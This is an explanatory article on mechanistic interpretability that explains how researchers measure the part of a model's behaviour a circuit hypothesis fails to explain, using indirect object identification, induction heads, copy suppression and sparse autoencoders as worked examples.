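# What the Unexplained Part of a Circuit Hypothesis Reveals About How Neural Networks Compute

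## What is the unexplained remainder of a circuit hypothesis?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. An automatic training process adjusts a network's millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well. Nobody writes the algorithm the network ends up using, so researchers try to work it out from the weights. Most of this research concerns language models, and it usually explains a behaviour in terms of a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections thought to produce that behaviour. A circuit hypothesis is a claim about which components matter for a behaviour and what each of them computes.

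Suppose researchers hypothesize that 20 of a model's 150 components produce a certain behaviour. To test this, they disturb the other 130 and run the model again. If those 130 did not affect the behaviour, the model would perform as well as before. It usually performs worse, and the gap in performance between the original model and the disturbed one is the hypothesis's unexplained remainder.

The gap between a model's behavior and what a circuit hypothesis explains is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because different causes can produce the same gap. The model may run a second procedure alongside the proposed one, which the researchers have missed. Or the hypothesis may be complete, and the intervention used to test it disrupts the procedure it describes.

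### Loss, and the transformer as a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard measure of its predictions is the next-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions in many texts. At a single position, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, 3.00 if it gave 5%, and 0 if it gave 100%. A remainder of 0.1 in loss means the right token's probability is, on geometric average, about 10% lower than in the undisturbed model.

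The loss does not depend on how the model distributes the remaining probability among the wrong tokens. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) treats this as useful for testing hypotheses, because components that only shift probability from one wrong answer to another need no explanation.

Current language models are mostly transformers, which circuit researchers tend to describe in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts a running total for that token's position, called the residual stream, which passes through all the layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head weights earlier tokens and copies information from them into the current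 position's stream. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their output to it, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total into one raw score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

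This makes the network easy to draw as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLPs, and an edge connects one component's output to another's input. It also lets researchers replace one head's contribution to the sum with a different vector and leave every other contribution alone. They can also make the replacement on a single edge, so that one later component receives the altered vector while the others still receive the original.

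### A first example: indirect object identification

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It is tiny by today's standards, and researchers have probably studied its internals more than those of any other language model. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", it continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI).

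The usual score on this task is the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the right answer, Mary, minus its logit for the wrong one, John. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such prompts and found an average difference of 3.56, with the right name getting the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John.

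Their hypothesis was that the model follows a three-step procedure. It finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They assigned these steps to particular attention heads:

- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the stream.
- S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it turns the next group's attention away from John.
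- Name Mover Heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

The circuit has 26 heads, including four further groups, among them heads that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues then ablated all the other heads by replacing their outputs with uninformative ones. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score and left a remainder of 13%. The odds in favor of Mary fell from 35:1 to about 22:1.

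This 2022 figure became a reference point for the field, but the 26 heads did not produce it alone, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Three kinds of ablation

Zero ablation sets a component's activation, meaning its output on a given input, to zero. It is the simplest replacement but the hardest to justify, because a head may write much the same vector on every prompt, and later components may have come to depend on that constant vector. Zeroing the head then removes the constant along with any information the head carried. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and got noisy results.

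Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set. This removes only the information that varies within the set, so the choice of set determines what the test removes. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same sentence templates but three unrelated names. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept the information that one of the names occurs twice, which the whole proposed algorithm depends on.

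Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random from the dataset. *Causal Scrubbing*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2022, justifies this by arguing that "this component doesn't matter" should mean only that the component's output holds no task-relevant information about the current input. The model may well still need that output to have an ordinary size and shape. A resampled activation is ordinary in every respect except that it comes from the wrong input. For tasks such as IOI, the other input is often a counterfactual prompt, altered to have a different correct answer.

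All these replacements can hurt a model's performance for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The results also depend on whether researchers replace activations edge by edge or component by component. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) evaluates each circuit at two settings. In the strict setting, only the edges in the circuit carry original activations. In the permissive setting, a component with at least one edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges intact. This preserves more of the original computation, so the same circuit can have a different remainder in each setting.

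### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Ablating the complement, which is everything in the model outside the circuit, does not test what the components inside the circuit compute. Causal scrubbing also resamples the activations of those components. In a single run, it makes every activation swap that would be harmless if the hypothesis were true, then measures the loss.

Defining the unexplained remainder requires a formal hypothesis with three parts. The first is the graph of the model. The second is the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes are simple features of the input. The third is a correspondence that pairs each node of the interpretation with a component of the model. Unpaired components count as unimportant.

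Redwood Research explains the procedure with a toy model. Its input is three numbers, and each input comes with a true-or-false label that the model should predict. Components A, B and C read the numbers and feed into D, which produces the answer. The interpretation has three nodes:

- A checks whether the first number is greater than 3.
- B checks whether the second number is greater than 3.
- D checks whether at least one of those two checks succeeded.

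C has no counterpart, and the third number plays no role. The example below shows one run of the test. The first two inputs come from Redwood Research, and the rest are made up for illustration.

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". The loss at the end will use this label.
2. On the reference input D's check succeeds. If the hypothesis holds, any other input on which D's check succeeds should do just as well, so draw one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
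3. On (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds and B's fails. For A, draw any input whose first number is above 3, say (4, 1, 9). For B, draw any input whose second number is not above 3, say (6, 2, 5).
4. Randomise what should be irrelevant. A keeps the 4, but its second and third numbers now come from some other random input. B keeps the 2 and gets its first and third numbers from yet another. C runs on a random input of its own.
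5. Feed the resulting activations of A, B and C into D, read off the model's answer, and compute the loss against the label "true" from step 1.
6. Repeat with fresh draws many times and average. The result is the scrubbed loss.

By step 5, D is computing from activations taken from five different inputs, and only the reference input's label remains. If the hypothesis is right, D's answer is as good as before, because D still receives one success and one failure, plus something meaningless from C. If the loss goes up, at least one of the swaps did harm, and the increase in loss is the unexplained remainder.

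The procedure tests only whether inputs that agree on the feature are interchangeable at component A. It doesn't specify which activation of A represents a "success". Redwood Research acknowledges that interchangeability is a weaker claim than the one researchers want to make, and that some false hypotheses can pass the test.

### From a gap to a percentage

A rise of 0.4 in loss may be a lot for one behaviour and little for another, so researchers usually report the remainder relative to something. For causal scrubbing the score is loss recovered:

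loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

The baseline represents having no explanation at all. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up of the method by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, uses the loss that results from shuffling the correct labels among the model's outputs. Other baselines give different percentages.

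If the baseline loss is 5.0, the model's loss is 3.0 and the scrubbed loss is 3.4, then the loss recovered is 1.6 out of 2.0, or 80%, and the remainder is 0.4, or 20%. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed the earlier occurrence. Redwood Research's first hypothesis about them scored 35% on loss recovered, and a refined version scored 86%.

The score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. In the same example, a scrubbed loss of 2.9 would give 105%. This can happen when the complement contains something that is harmful on the dataset being used. The IOI heads that push against the right answer are an example, since removing them improves the score on prompts where the rest of the circuit already gets the name right. A scrubbed loss of 5.2 would give −10%. A scrubbed model combines activations from unrelated inputs, and the mixture can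 produce confident wrong predictions that result in a higher loss than the baseline. Chan and colleagues call the percentage an "arithmetic aid" and do not think it means much as a fraction.

Loss recovered can also hide errors because it compares averages, so inputs on which the scrubbed model does better offset inputs on which it does worse. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this in one of their measures by averaging the absolute difference in loss on each token. Their "proportion explained" cannot go above 100%, though it can go below zero.

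When researchers ablate the complement of a circuit and score a task, the corresponding measure is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behavioural score that the circuit reproduces by itself. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the now common formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the score, usually a logit difference. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated. The empty circuit's score is often negative when the replacements come from a counterfactual prompt, because a model that runs entirely on that prompt favors that prompt's answer. If m(G) = 3.0 and m(∅) = −1.0, a circuit with m(C) = 2.4 has a faithfulness of 3.4 / 4.0, or 85%. A circuit that scores 3.4, higher than the full model, has a faithfulness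 of 110%, and one that scores −1.6, lower than the empty circuit, has a faithfulness of −15%.

Faithfulness scores can fall below 0 or above 1. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on a different task, recalling which object is in which box, where its faithfulness was −0.17. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 1.167 and 1.486 for IOI circuits found by two automatic search methods. A score of 1.486 is no better than one of 0.514, because in both cases the circuit misses the model's behaviour by about half.

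Wang and colleagues did not subtract an empty circuit in 2022. Their 87% is simply 3.10 divided by 3.56. Zhang and colleagues applied the normalised formula to the same 26 heads in September 2026, with three kinds of replacement:

| Replacement for the ablated heads | Faithfulness of the 2022 IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 |
| Constants optimised to keep the output close to the full model's | 0.906 |
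| Resampling from prompts with three different names | 0.644 |

The remainder of one published circuit is about 4% or about 36%, depending on what replaces the heads left out of the circuit. The new formula can explain little of the rise from 87% to 95.6% under mean ablation, because an empty circuit with no information about the names should score near zero, and subtracting that score changes little. So the two set-ups probably differ in other ways as well.

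Zhang and colleagues also looked at the prompts on which GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. Under mean ablation, the circuit made the same mistake on only 15.2% of them. The model errs on less than 1% of IOI prompts, so this mismatch barely affects an average over all prompts.

"Faithfulness" has other definitions in some papers. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines it as a distance between the model's behaviour and the circuit's, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a particular distance between the output probabilities of the two. Lower is better on these scales, and zero means a perfect match, whereas zero on the normalised scale means that the circuit does no better than an empty one.

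### Where a behaviour happens and how

A circuit hypothesis usually combines a localisation claim, that only certain parts of the network matter for the behaviour, with a mechanistic claim about what those parts compute. For IOI, the localisation claim is that the 26 heads are the ones that matter, and one mechanistic claim is that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on the position of the first "John".

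The 87% is evidence only about localisation. It would be the same if Wang and colleagues had misdescribed what every head in the circuit does, because the test runs those heads unchanged. Their evidence for what the heads do came from separate experiments. For example, to check that Name Mover Heads copy names, they calculated what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

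Causal scrubbing tests both claims together, so its remainder can count against either. In the toy model, suppose that A really checks whether the first number is greater than 5, not 3. The localisation claim is still true, and resampling C alone does not raise the loss. But when the full test replaces an 8 with a 4 in A's input, A's check fails and D gives the wrong answer. If instead A and B work exactly as hypothesised but C carries further information about the label, resampling C alone raises the loss. Researchers can therefore get a rough idea of which claim is wrong by running the weaker test as well as the full one, though the effects of separate swaps may not add up to their combined effect.

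A circuit can also get a good localisation score when it combines more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half the box task, and found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Yet the circuit for addition alone had failed on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone reached only 0.12 on addition. Someone who saw only the joint circuit's faithfulness scores could have wrongly concluded that it implemented a single algorithm.

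### What a remainder might consist of

There are seven main candidates, and several of them can be at work in the same gap.

- **Artefacts of the test:** the replacement activations may themselves damage the model, by giving later components combinations of inputs that never occur in normal use.
- **Sampling noise:** the size of the gap may depend on which prompts, random draws or dataset the researchers happened to use.
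- **Many small contributions:** a large number of components may each add a little to the behaviour, too little for any of them to earn a place in the circuit.
- **Backup pathways:** other parts of the model may be able to do the same job, and some may step in only after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair.
- **Superposition:** a layer may store more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap and replacing one disturbs others.
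- **Heuristics:** the model may have no single algorithm for the task and rely on a collection of partial rules, each of which favours some answers on some inputs.
- **Error:** the hypothesis may be wrong about which components matter or about what they compute.

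## Does the remainder shrink when the hypothesis is refined?

The remainder usually shrinks when researchers add something the circuit hypothesis had left out, such as a second source of input to a head. It usually grows when they say more exactly what a component does, because the test then has more activations to swap. In its 2022 study of induction heads, Redwood Research made both kinds of refinement and published a score for each step, which makes the study the best-documented case of researchers breaking a remainder into parts.

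### The textbook account of an induction head

The study used a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. Suppose a text mentions "Dursley" twice, and the model reads the name as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", an induction head attends to the first "ley" and makes "ley" more likely as the next token.

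To decide where to attend, a head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that key's position, and what it copies is called the value. The textbook account of induction, which goes back to Elhage and colleagues, makes a claim about each of these:

- The key at the first "ley" comes from a head in the first layer, the previous-token head, which has copied the information "urs came just before" to that position.
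- The query at the second "urs" comes from the token "urs" alone.
- The value at the first "ley" comes from the token "ley" alone.

Induction heads don't help on much of ordinary text, so the researchers tested the hypotheses only after certain tokens. To choose them, they compared two simple predictors on web text. One used only how often each token follows each other token in general. The other also used what had followed the same token earlier in the same text. The researchers kept a token if the second predictor did better after it, on average, by at least a small margin. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer at any particular position. On unfiltered text, the same hypotheses recover less of the loss.

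The model's loss after the listed tokens was 0.160. When the researchers ran the two induction heads on an unrelated text and the rest of the model as usual, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is what the induction heads contribute. The study uses 0.213 as its baseline and reports loss recovered as a percentage of that difference.

The researchers first tested the three claims one at a time. When they scrubbed everything that the account calls irrelevant to the values, they recovered 90% of the 0.053, compared with 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries. Scrubbing all three together recovered only 35%, which leaves about 0.034 unexplained. Redwood Research asked some of the people who had done the original work on induction heads to guess the result from a description of the experiment, and their guesses were roughly right.

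### What the refinements found

Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they write a transformed copy of the current token into the residual stream, in much the same way on every text. For the first refinement, the researchers guessed that the induction heads had learned to use these copies along with the token itself. They preserved the copies but kept taking the first layer's attention patterns from an unrelated text, because they still claimed that the patterns' variation between texts did not matter. The joint score rose from 35% to 62%, and the score for the claim about values reached 97%.

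The next refinement let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens. An induction head that matches both "D" and "urs" can find the right earlier passage more reliably than one that matches "urs" alone. This change brought the joint score to 76%.

The third refinement came from looking at individual first-layer heads, three of which often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At "Democratic", for example, one of them attended to all the previous occurrences of "Democratic". Repeated tokens appear in different places in different texts, so an attention pattern taken from another text points at the wrong words. The researchers therefore stopped scrubbing these three heads and the previous-token head, and the joint score jumped to 91%.

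The researchers were not satisfied with the 91%, because they had reached it by removing claims from the hypothesis. The test now left half of the first layer's heads untouched where they feed into the queries and keys, and the hypothesis no longer included any claim about what those heads did. A hypothesis that treats every part of the model as important would score 100% without explaining anything.

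The fourth refinement restored a claim about what the three first-layer heads contribute. First-layer heads read only the tokens themselves, so attending to five copies of "Democratic" gives the same output as attending to one. The researchers therefore split each head's output into what it would write if it attended only to the current token, plus an error term, and scrubbed the error term. They also resumed scrubbing the previous-token head. The joint score fell to 86%, but this hypothesis is more informative than the one that scored 91%, because it specifies what the heads contribute and holds up under much harsher swaps.

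Redwood Research's write-up reports 89% in its introduction but 86% at the end of its main text. The extra three points come from a fifth refinement, described in an appendix, which deals with exceptions in the previous-token head. In "I've", for instance, the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two pieces, and at "ve" the head skips over them and attends to "I". The head also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and swapped attention patterns only within each group. They called this rule "clearly somewhat wrong" because the exceptions differ among themselves.

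| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| 1. Adds average first-layer attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| 2. Adds the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| 3. Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 4. Treats repeated tokens as one | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
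| 5. Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

Most of the original remainder was therefore real computation that the textbook account had left out. The gains shrank as the corrections became more specific. The first refinement added 27 points by making one general observation about attention, while the fifth added three by listing punctuation marks and short words. Researchers disagree about whether such corrections could ever add up to 99%.

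### Why good separate scores give a poor joint score

The last column of the table is calculated from the published numbers and does not appear in the study. For the textbook account, it is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or about 36%, compared with a measured joint score of 35%. The other products are also within two percentage points of the measured joint scores.

We would expect this pattern if each wrong claim removed a fixed share of the benefit the others had left. That makes sense, because an induction head needs its query, key and value to be right at the same time. In most rows, the shortfalls are so small that multiplying the scores and adding up the shortfalls give similar answers. The two methods differ more for the textbook account, whose shortfalls are 49, 21 and 10 points. Adding the shortfalls predicts a score of 20%, multiplying the scores predicts about 36%, and the measured score was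 35%.

If the pattern holds more widely, a large hypothesis can leave a large remainder even when no single part of it is bad. Ten independent claims that each score 97% would together score 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%, leaving about a quarter of the behaviour unexplained. To reach 99% jointly, each claim would have to score about 99.9%.

The pattern does not hold under every measure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues returned to induction in 2023 with a two-layer model of the same design, and scored hypotheses by the absolute difference in loss on each token. Their versions of the three textbook claims scored 64.1% for values, 48.7% for queries and 53.3% for keys. The product of these scores is 17%, but the joint score was 28.2%. After a refinement much like Redwood Research's first, the product was 35% and the joint score 48.6%. The use of absolute differences is a likely reason the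 joint scores were higher. If scrubbing the query raises a token's loss and scrubbing the value lowers it, each change counts as an error when tested alone, but the two partly cancel when tested together.

### A second job for the same head

More remained unexplained under the stricter measure. Even with a three-token window added, the hypothesis of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached only 55.2%, although it now included every pathway they thought induction should need. To see where the remainder fell, they ran the scrubbed model on individual passages and coloured each token by how much its loss had changed.

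One passage was a news article about the musician Jon Batiste and the Newport festivals. The scrubbed model did worse on tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport" when they had already occurred in the article, even if the text just before them did not repeat an earlier sequence. The researchers concluded that one of the two induction heads also follows a cruder rule, which they called parroting: a token that has appeared before is likely to appear again, some tokens more so than others.

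To check this, they scored the hypothesis on two narrower sets of tokens. Their figures imply that it explained about 76% where induction was helpful and about 46% where copying any earlier token was helpful. Adding the pathways that parroting needs raised the overall score from 55.2% to 73.5%. Much of the remainder therefore came from a different behaviour that shared a head with induction, and a more accurate description of induction could not have removed that part.

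On one token in the same passage, scrubbing lowered the loss. "Newport Folk" had appeared earlier, so the original model predicted "Folk" after the next "Newport", but the article continued with "Jazz". The scrubbed model was worse at induction, so it predicted "Folk" less strongly.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small includes heads that lower the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text and concludes that it stops the model from repeating words too readily. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

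To measure how much of the head's effect this account covers, they kept only the head's attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next. From what the head writes when it attends to one of those tokens, they kept only the part that lowers the same token's logit. They replaced the rest with average values and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones. The account explained 76.9% on a scale where 0% means averaging away the head's whole direct effect on the output.

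Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it attends gave 95.2%. Their product is 77.2%, so the multiplication pattern also holds in a different model and with a different measure.

The 76.9% depends on how the effect is measured. When McDougall and colleagues used average loss instead, the account explained 82%, but with absolute differences in loss it explained only 45%. They also applied the same restrictions to other late heads, which the account does not describe. None scored as high as the copy-suppression head, but for many of them, one or the other of the two restrictions preserved more than half of the effect. A score somewhat above 50% is therefore weak evidence that a head suppresses copying, and it is more useful to compare the 76.9% with the scores of those other heads than with zero.

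The account also leaves out when the head acts and how strongly. Under this account, the head attends to words the model predicts will be repeated, but the test keeps the head's real attention weights on those words. In an appendix, McDougall and colleagues tried to explain the weights too, by recomputing the head's attention using only how strongly the residual stream already pointed towards each earlier word as the next token. This recovered 25%, even though they didn't change what the head writes.

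They then examined the worst failures. The head often attended most to a capitalised word, nine times as often as their reconstruction did, so the reconstruction was missing names. They revised the hypothesis to let the head respond to closely related tokens too, such as "pier" and "Pier" or a singular and its plural, and fitted a scale and an offset for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The score rose to 61%, though some of that gain probably reflects the fitting of so many numbers more than any new understanding.

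Names remained a problem after the repair. Of 6,000 cases, 57 still differed substantially from the original model, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the head is still suppressing copies in these cases and that their description of its attention is too narrow. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post on the same work, describes the head's query input as the main thing the project failed to understand.

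In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue between interpretability researchers, Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, gave a figure of 30–40% for the more specific account. The paper's own figures are the 25% and 61% above. Another participant objected that 30–40% is not a complete explanation, and that explanations may need "many nines of reliability". The dialogue also includes a guess that replacing induction heads with a few lines of code that did only strict induction might recover 10–20% of the loss. Nobody in the dialogue had run that experiment, but the guess fits the trade-off in both studies, since the code would specify everything the heads do but score lower than any of the hypotheses in Redwood Research's study.

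### Measuring the trade-off

To explore this trade-off, Redwood Research recommends starting with a hypothesis broad enough to fit the model's behaviour, then making more specific claims and tracking the score. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) measure both sides of the trade-off in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and studied what each layer represents. One hypothesis is that a layer has already added the first two numbers and still holds the third separately. To test this on 2 + 3 + 4, the researchers replace the activations that supposedly hold the first sum with those from another problem, such as 5 + 1 + 8. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 10, which is 6 + 4. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

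In the middle layers, every hypothesis about a partial sum correctly predicted the results of some swaps but not others. The only hypothesis that scored 100% at every layer was that the activations carry whatever is needed to produce the total, which is true of any model that gets the answer right.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measured a hypothesis's strength, the share of inputs for which it makes a substantive claim, and let different hypotheses cover different inputs. On a second task, with 64 short logical formulas, no single hypothesis covered more than half of the inputs when the researchers required a perfect score. One combination of hypotheses covered 75% and another 88%. When the researchers accepted a score of 80%, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, so anyone who tolerated a 20% remainder could not have told the rival hypotheses apart.

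Combining hypotheses like this risks overfitting. The procedure assigns each input to whichever hypothesis happens to work for it, so some of the extra coverage may come from this sorting alone.

### Building the next hypothesis from the failures

Redwood Research and McDougall's group found their refinements mostly by inspecting attention patterns and reading failed examples. More recent work tries to make the search for refinements systematic. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) prompts language-model agents to make a falsifiable claim about a component and to address why any earlier hypotheses failed.

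Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort the inputs instead. They swap activations between two inputs in both directions, and link the pair if both swaps give the predicted answers. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. The hypothesis works inside that group, and what its members have in common suggests what the hypothesis is missing. They also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This guards against the overfitting risk described above.

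Their clearest success is a toy problem. They trained GPT-2 small to judge whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. They began with a deliberately poor hypothesis, that one location in layer 7 holds the final answer. It passed 78% of the swaps. The inputs where it worked were mostly ones where "A and B" was false. The final answer then equals C, so that location evidently held C. The researchers added "A and B" as a separate step and repeated the procedure, which split that step into A and B. The failures had led them to the whole algorithm and ruled out a logically equivalent one, "(A or C) and (B or C)".

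On a pretrained model, the method found where a hypothesis fails but did not repair it. Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements, such as one about who fills a cup with beer, and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of the input pairs had links. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but badly for the six in between. A classifier using the model's internal features could pick out new inputs on which 98% of swaps succeeded. Other researchers had already found the same pattern by hand. Sorting the inputs also does not show how the model retrieves the statements in the middle.

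The third test, on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, undermined its starting hypothesis. Li and colleagues looked for a part of the model's activations that stores which language people speak in a given city. With the best candidate, only 14.3% of swaps on new examples succeeded. Sorting the inputs produced groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities within which about 98% of swaps succeeded. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English" even if the activations store nothing about language. Only swaps between languages could have supported the hypothesis, and most of them failed.

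## How much model capability does a small remainder stand for?

Redwood Research's last hypothesis about induction heads recovered 89% of the loss, where 100% was only the 0.053 difference in loss that two attention heads make. If the researchers had measured from a baseline 1.0 above the model's loss, even the textbook account would have scored about 97% instead of 35%.

A hypothesis that scores a high percentage can also leave out most of what makes a model capable. Loss falls very slowly as developers spend more on training, so a difference of a few hundredths in loss can separate one generation of models from the next. It therefore helps to ask how weak an ordinary model with the same loss as the scrubbed one would be.

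### Choosing a baseline

The same remainder gives a higher percentage of loss recovered when the baseline is worse. With a remainder of 0.4, the loss recovered is 60% if the baseline's loss is 1.0 above the model's, 90% if it is 4.0 above, and 95% if it is 8.0 above.

Zero ablation usually gives the highest score. Setting the whole residual stream to zero at some layer deprives the later layers of all their input and raises the loss so much that almost any replacement looks good. Mean ablation is milder because the later layers still receive roughly typical input, though it carries no information about the current text. A word-frequency baseline doesn't use the network, and instead predicts each token from how common it is (a unigram baseline) or from which tokens tend to follow the previous one (a bigram baseline). With this baseline, a score above 0% means that the scrubbed model predicts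 better than token frequencies alone.

Shuffling the labels can create a baseline that is very easy to beat when a model is confident, because many of its confident answers become wrong. For example, Redwood Research's final hypothesis about a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced recovered 72% of the loss, with a scrubbed loss of 1.22. Since 26% of the strings in the dataset were balanced, always giving a 26% chance of "balanced" would have produced a loss of 0.573, less than half as much. If the original classifier's loss was close to zero, the shuffled-label baseline must have been about 4.4, and the same hypothesis would have scored about −113% with the constant guess as the baseline.

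Redwood Research agreed that its write-up should have included the constant guess, but still considered the result meaningful because confident mistakes had inflated the scrubbed model's loss. Redwood expected that refitting the model's outputs to be less confident would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. A critic replied that nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without a very good justification. The refit would help settle this because, unlike the 72% figure, it would show whether the scrubbed model still carries information about the right answer.

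A weaker model can also serve as the baseline. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Neel Nanda suggested measuring how much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 an explanation covers. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objected that this only rescales the same number and leaves open how high it needs to be. He is right about the rescaling, but the new scale is easier to interpret because 0% means the explanation does no better than GPT-2.

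### Converting a remainder into training compute

Comparing the scrubbed model with a whole series of weaker models gives its compute equivalent, which is the training compute of an ordinary model with the same loss. The calculation relies on a scaling law, an empirical formula for how loss falls as training compute C grows:

L(C) = L∞ + k · C^(−a)

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible loss, which more training can remove. The constants k and a come from fitting the formula to models of different sizes.

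Call the original model's reducible loss R, so that R = k · C^(−a), and call the remainder Δ. The scrubbed model's loss is then L∞ + R + Δ. An ordinary model trained with compute C′ has the same loss if

k · C′^(−a) = R + Δ

Dividing this by the equation for R removes k:

(C′/C)^(−a) = 1 + Δ/R

and solving for the compute ratio gives

C′/C = (1 + Δ/R)^(−1/a)

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute, and the exponent a is small for language models. With a = 0.05, the factor is 2^20, or about a million. A modest increase in loss is therefore equivalent to a very large cut in training compute.

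The table below assumes a reducible loss of 1.0 and a baseline loss 4.0 above the model's, both made up for illustration. The last column shows how much the result depends on the exponent.

| Loss recovered | Remainder | Compute equivalent, a = 0.05 | Compute equivalent, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 2.6% | 16% |
| 98% | 0.08 | 21% | 46% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 46% | 68% |
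| 99.9% | 0.004 | 92% | 96% |

With a = 0.05, an explanation that recovers 90% of the loss performs like a model trained with about a thousandth of the compute. Raising recovery from 98% to 99% more than doubles the equivalent compute. For very small remainders, the share of compute lost is roughly Δ/(aR), or about 2% for a remainder of 0.001.

The formula doesn't include the baseline, so a remainder of 0.08 stands for 21% of the compute whether the chosen baseline turns it into 98% or 99%. But the result does depend on the reducible loss, R, and therefore on L∞, which researchers can only estimate by extrapolation. If R were 0.5 instead of 1.0, the remainder of 0.04 in the 99% row would stand for 21% of the compute, not 46%.

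Some researchers who want to reverse-engineer whole models aim to explain a randomly chosen part well enough to match 90% of the training compute. In the illustrative example with a = 0.05, this requires a loss recovered of about 99.87%.

### The sparse autoencoder in GPT-4

OpenAI applied this measure to one of its own models in 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope these features are easier to understand than the raw activations. Because the rewriting is imperfect, they test it by putting the rewritten activations back into the model and measuring how much worse the model gets.

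In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the stream at that point with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On the older scale, which uses zero ablation as the baseline, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%.

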